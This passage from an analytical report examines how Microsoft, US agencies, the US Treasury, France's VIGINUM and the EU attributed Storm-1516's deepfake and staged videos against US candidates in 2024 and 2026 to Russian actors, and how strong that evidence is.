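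The Ukrainian Week also says that over 40 percent of the stories in the 1,000 videos it reports were aimed at Ukraine and about a third at foreign elections. Meduza gives the same proportions for Bloomberg's stories. The Ukrainian Week most likely combined Sensity AI's total with Bloomberg's percentages and attributed the result to Microsoft. Sensity AI's total is itself uncertain, because Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe a core set of only 60 videos that the company identified as manipulated with AI. The 1,000 figure is therefore not a reliable count of Storm-1516's videos.

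### The midterm videos of October 2026

Two years after the Walz video, someone used almost the same script against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened there, an X account posted two videos of a man who gave the name of one of Talarico's former pupils and falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault. The real former pupil told Lead Stories that he was not the person on screen, that Talarico had never abused him and that Talarico had been "a great teacher" (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He suspected that someone had fed pictures from his Facebook page to an AI tool.

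There was little argument this time about how the videos were made. Lead Stories ran the two videos through a detection tool, which gave them scores of 99.1 and 99.8 percent for being AI-generated. These scores measure the software's confidence and are not proof, but the man's lips also didn't match his words and his body was unnaturally still. Hany Farid, who had found no AI in the hit-and-run video, judged that AI had probably generated this one, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

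The other target was Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. A video made to look like a newscast used pictures of his former staff and attributed invented claims to a former intern, who told the Associated Press that they were "completely made up". Farid thought this video also involved AI, but called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

Linvill told the Associated Press that both videos were probably Storm-1516's work, because the accounts that shared them had shared the group's earlier material. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, attributed the Talarico videos to the group with high confidence, and that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, also blamed Storm-1516.

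The Talarico videos drew more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to a count YAC News credits to the security company Alethea. That is under a fifth of what the Walz video drew in its first day, but a Senate race in one state attracts less attention than a presidential election, so the gap is weak evidence of whether AI helped or hurt. The Talarico videos do show that a wholly synthetic witness can now reach a far larger audience than the altered Harris clip did in 2024. The witness did not have to be well made, since the man whose identity the operators stole called the result "very bad AI".

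## Who was held responsible, and on what evidence

An analyst who attributes a video to Storm-1516 may mean that the people who made the group's earlier videos also made this one, that those people are Russian, or that the Russian state directed them. Proving the first two claims would not prove the third, because a private studio in Saint Petersburg could make such videos for any paying customer.

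*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts analysts' evidence by type. Technical evidence includes web registrations, IP addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how an operation works, such as which accounts post together. Contextual evidence concerns the message, its timing and who gains from it. Repeated behaviour is better evidence that operations share a maker than that the maker is Russian, because people outside Russia can copy a method or share the Kremlin's opinions. Showing that a maker is Russian usually takes a technical link to a person or an organisation, and showing that the state directed the work takes contracts, payments or messages, which outsiders seldom see.

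Microsoft published behavioural evidence that the same group made the videos: the staged interviews, the reused website and the familiar pattern of sharing. As evidence that the videos came from Russia, it pointed to the help of RT and Sputnik staff. This shows that people working for Russia promoted the videos, but not quite that they made them. For Ruza Flood, Microsoft reported that employees of ANO Dialog had created two of the group's outlets within two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The election reports contain no comparable evidence for Storm-1516.

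Microsoft gave a confidence level for only one of the videos it attributed to Storm-1516, the one about Walz. The level was "moderate confidence", which Microsoft did not define. Smith and colleagues place the phrase at 40 to 59 out of 100 on a Microsoft scale, equivalent to "roughly even" on an older scale for intelligence analysts. That conversion may be too literal, since analysts also use "confidence" to describe how good their sources are. Still, Microsoft was clearly less sure of this attribution than of the one for the hit-and-run video, which it made without qualification.

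### Microsoft and the US government, in order of date

Microsoft was first to attribute the hit-and-run video, on 17 September 2024. Six days later, in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), the US intelligence agencies judged that "Russian influence actors" had staged it and had also altered videos of Harris's speeches. They gave neither a confidence level nor a basis for the judgment. Most of the update concerned generative AI, which the agencies thought was speeding up foreign influence operations without revolutionising them. They cited the hit-and-run video as an example of cruder methods and AI enhancement, but did not specify which applied to it.

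US agencies attributed the Walz material to Russian influence actors on 22 October in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), citing "newly available intelligence" and signs of manipulation that matched earlier Russian work. An ODNI official told reporters that staged videos in which someone speaks directly to the camera were a known Russian tactic, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024). Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 the next day.

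ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect election systems, then issued two joint statements. On 25 October, they attributed a video that falsely showed someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania to Russian influence actors (ODNI, 2024). On 1 November, they did the same for a video that falsely showed people claiming to be Haitians voting illegally in several Georgia counties (ODNI, 2024). In both cases, the agencies cited "information available" to them and the earlier activities of Russian influence actors. Election officials in the two states had already debunked the videos. In the November statement, the agencies also attributed a video falsely accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an American entertainer, but they gave no basis for that attribution.

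None of these four documents mentions Storm-1516; outsiders made the link to the group. Michigan Public credits researchers, not officials, with recognising the group's habits in the Walz and hit-and-run videos. Microsoft's election series had ended by the time of the joint statements, but VIGINUM later counted at least twelve Storm-1516 operations against the US election between April and November 2024, including one about destroyed ballots.

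### Did two investigations reach the same answer?

Microsoft wrote in October that ODNI had "confirmed" its finding about the hit-and-run video. ODNI confirmed only that Russians had staged the video, and did not name the group or cite Microsoft. Its analysts had six days to read Microsoft's report, but the published documents do not show whether the agencies relied on it or reached their judgment separately.

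The Walz case is better evidence that Microsoft reached its own judgment. ODNI published first, citing intelligence newly available to it. If Microsoft had only repeated the government's judgment a day later, it would have had little reason to lower the confidence to moderate. But it is harder to establish which group was responsible than which country, so Microsoft had reason to be more cautious anyway.

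Even if Microsoft and the US government reached their conclusions independently, both relied partly on the videos' resemblance to earlier Russian ones. Linvill and Warren had publicly described the Storm-1516 pattern in December 2023, so a skilled imitator could have copied it and fooled both sets of analysts, unless the government's undisclosed intelligence included more direct evidence.

### Does a joint change of target show Kremlin direction?

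Microsoft based its argument for state direction on timing. It said every Russian group had turned on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of each of three consecutive presidential elections. This pattern supports the argument only to the extent that a joint shift is more likely if the Kremlin ordered it than if nobody did.

In 2024, groups acting alone were probably about as likely to turn on Harris as groups working together, because the Democrats had just changed their candidate. The timing helps Microsoft's case a little, because groups acting alone could have switched at scattered times from late July onwards, but Storm-1516 and Storm-1679 both switched around the end of August. However, Harris accepted the nomination at her party's convention on 22 August, which gave every group the same cue.

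The elections of 2016 and 2020 would make better tests, since the Democrats did not replace their candidate in either summer, but Microsoft's report gives no dates, posts or group names for those years. Storm-1516 did not exist then, so the groups that moved at the same time cannot all have been the same in every election. Americans pay most attention to a campaign in its last 90 days, and separate groups that dislike the same candidate would be busiest then.

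Other evidence shows that the state backs at least one of these groups. Microsoft cites US Justice Department disclosures that Russia's Presidential Administration backs Ruza Flood. Later evidence ties Storm-1516 to military intelligence instead. If both links are right, a single order to the two groups would probably have come from somebody above both, as Microsoft claims. But the two sponsors could also have reacted separately to the same news. Meduza reports that two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, directs Russia's information war abroad. Their account makes central control more plausible, but it is not evidence of a particular order in August 2024.

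### The American sanctions of December 2024

On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin, of trying to interfere in the US election. According to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had directed Korovin and his staff in operations aimed at the election since at least 2024.

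According to the Treasury, the center's staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly and spread them across websites posing as news outlets, so that the stories seemed to corroborate one another. They built their own server for the AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU paid the center and a network of helpers in the United States to maintain the server and at least 100 websites, and it helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury also said the center "manipulated a video" to make baseless accusations about a 2024 vice-presidential candidate.

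The Treasury did not name Walz or Storm-1516, though the video is almost certainly the one about him. It mentioned the manipulation separately from the center's use of generative AI, so the announcement does not establish how the video was made. But the Treasury went much further than Microsoft on state direction, alleging that a named organisation took orders and money from a named intelligence service. The sanctions block any property the center and Korovin have in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. They did not require a trial, and the Treasury published no bank records or messages with the announcement.

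### Dougan and the military intelligence officer

On 23 October, the day of Microsoft's last election report, The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents from a European intelligence service. According to VIGINUM's summary, the documents identify Yuri Khoroshenky as an officer of GRU Unit 29155 who financed and coordinated the operation. He allegedly sent money to John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff, from April 2022 and met regularly with him and Korovin. The Post also reported that Korovin had written to Russia's defence ministry in 2019, offering to wage an internet war against the United States on its own territory. When Western companies blocked several of Dougan's websites in early 2024, he may have turned to the center and the GRU for a new server.

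The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, associates Unit 29155 with assassinations, bombings and cyberattacks, which makes it an unusual sponsor for a group that produces scandal videos. According to Meduza, Ukrainian intelligence also believes that the unit paid for the group's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates the group.

VIGINUM tested parts of this account in its May 2025 report and was surest about Dougan's role. By March 2025 it had linked at least 293 websites to the CopyCop network by how their operators registered, configured and used them. The network grew around personal sites that Dougan openly claimed, such as one selling computer equipment. VIGINUM concluded that he registers and maintains the network's sites and may also help make the stories.

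VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky, Unit 29155 or the center was directly involved. It did find a man with nearly the same surname listed as the center's deputy director, alongside Dougan and Korovin, in the programme of a Moscow conference in October 2022. Leaked data include a Khoroshenky with the same first name and patronymic, whose address is given as GRU headquarters. VIGINUM also found that the center shared a Moscow office with several Dugin-linked organisations, and that Dougan had appeared in videos filmed there. These findings support the Post's account of who knew whom, but they do not show who commissioned any of the videos.

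The American, Ukrainian and European accounts of the GRU's role broadly agree, but they may not be independent, because allied intelligence services share information. Outsiders cannot tell how many original sources the three accounts draw on.

### Former staff of the Internet Research Agency

According to VIGINUM, Microsoft thought in 2024 that Storm-1516 had grown out of the Internet Research Agency, Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll farm in Saint Petersburg, and that the agency's veterans might be running the new operation from the same city. In March 2025 Microsoft renamed the group Neva Flood, after the river that runs through Saint Petersburg. Under Microsoft's naming rule, as CRN described it, the change meant that the company had become highly confident of the group's origin or identity.

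VIGINUM could not confirm all of Microsoft's account, but it found considerable overlap between Storm-1516 and Project Lakhta, the wider influence enterprise that Prigozhin built. At least 17 of the news outlets that Storm-1516 used had earlier carried Lakhta's material. The two operations also acted together twice, in ways that VIGINUM considers impossible without coordination. On 20 October 2023 someone registered a website that pretended to recruit Frenchmen for Ukraine's Azov unit, and VIGINUM attributes the site to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days later Storm-1516 drew attention to the site with a video of a supposed Algerian recruit. A similar pairing followed in December.

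VIGINUM also suggests that people and methods moved to Storm-1516 after Prigozhin's death, when others reorganised his network. But the first Storm-1516 story on its list appeared on 20 August 2023, three days before his plane crashed. A transfer may have begun earlier, since his failed mutiny that June had already put his businesses in doubt, or the operation may have started under other management and hired his people later.

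### French and European judgments

France used the report to condemn Russia publicly on 6 May 2025. The French foreign ministry stated flatly that Russia had created Storm-1516, but then wrote that the operation was "reportedly linked" to people and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the government. The second statement is closer to what VIGINUM had been able to establish.

The European Union imposed sanctions on Dougan that December. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) describes him as "publicly accused" of running CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516, and cites reports from Western authorities and independent investigators that linked him to the GRU and the center. The decision adds a legal penalty and the agreement of the member states, but little new evidence. It also lists several officers of Unit 29155, for cyberattacks and not for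 Storm-1516's videos.

The difference between the American and French positions affects how much blame falls on the Russian government. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of state responsibility from research on cyberattacks. In a "state-shaped" operation, outsiders run the operation with some government support, whereas in a "state-ordered" one, the government uses outsiders to act on its behalf. The Treasury's account fits the "state-ordered" category, while VIGINUM's own findings would fit either.

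### Denials and objections

Russia has said little publicly. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the 2026 midterm videos, though MPR News notes that it has previously denied interfering in US elections. That general denial does not address the payments, the server or the websites.

Smith and colleagues raise a more useful objection, that when social media platforms publish attributions without the technical data behind them, outsiders cannot judge the method. The same objection applies to Microsoft's and ODNI's reports, although intelligence agencies have a better reason to withhold the data because disclosure can expose a source.

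In the United States the main objections were political. Republicans argued that the Biden administration's work against foreign disinformation had restricted conservatives' freedom of speech, as Barnes reported for the New York Times. Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's director of national intelligence, accused the intelligence agencies of "politicized weaponization of intelligence", according to Newsday. The free-speech complaint concerns what officials did with their findings, not who made the videos.

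### What became of the American offices

The Trump administration closed or shrank most of the offices behind the 2024 statements. Barnes reports that CISA shut down its election-defence work early in the new term and that Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to disband its task force on foreign influence. A former CISA election specialist told CNN (2026) that the freeze on the agency's election work was "devastating" and that he had resigned after it.

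ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had warned the public about the Harris and ballot videos, lasted until the summer of 2025, when officials called it "redundant". The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that opposed ending the center, described it as the last federal body dedicated to tracking such operations. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported that ODNI moved many of the center's duties to two other intelligence offices, arguing that the center's coordination with social media companies had raised constitutional concerns. The two officials took up the role of coordinating intelligence on election threats only in May 2026, after months in which it was unclear whether anyone held it. Defense One (2026) reported that the 2026 annual assessment of threats to the United States left out foreign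 threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade.

### Attribution in the 2026 midterms

The intelligence agencies continued to study Russian influence, but the public learned of their findings mostly through leaks and politicians. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new campaign, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). Congress received a classified report in October, and Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described it to reporters on 21 October (Landay, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, 2026).

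Warner and Himes said Russia was using disinformation against Democrats and opposing candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) says the report described the use of AI tools to undermine trust in individual candidates. Both men hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been and said they knew of no country trying to tamper with votes, according to Matishak's *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026). They reported better access to intelligence under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

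In 2024, ODNI publicly attributed the Walz video six days after it appeared. Eight days after the videos about James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, the Associated Press was relying on academic researchers to attribute them, and CISA had not answered its questions. The researchers' evidence was mainly behavioural. A network of 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post at once, NPR reported, and about twelve hours later three large accounts with a record of spreading Storm-1516 stories posted one of the videos. This is good evidence of a common distributor, and probably of a common maker, but it cannot show who gave the order.

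Democratic lawmakers had also prepared for the possibility that Trump himself would allege foreign interference and refuse to accept the results, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026).
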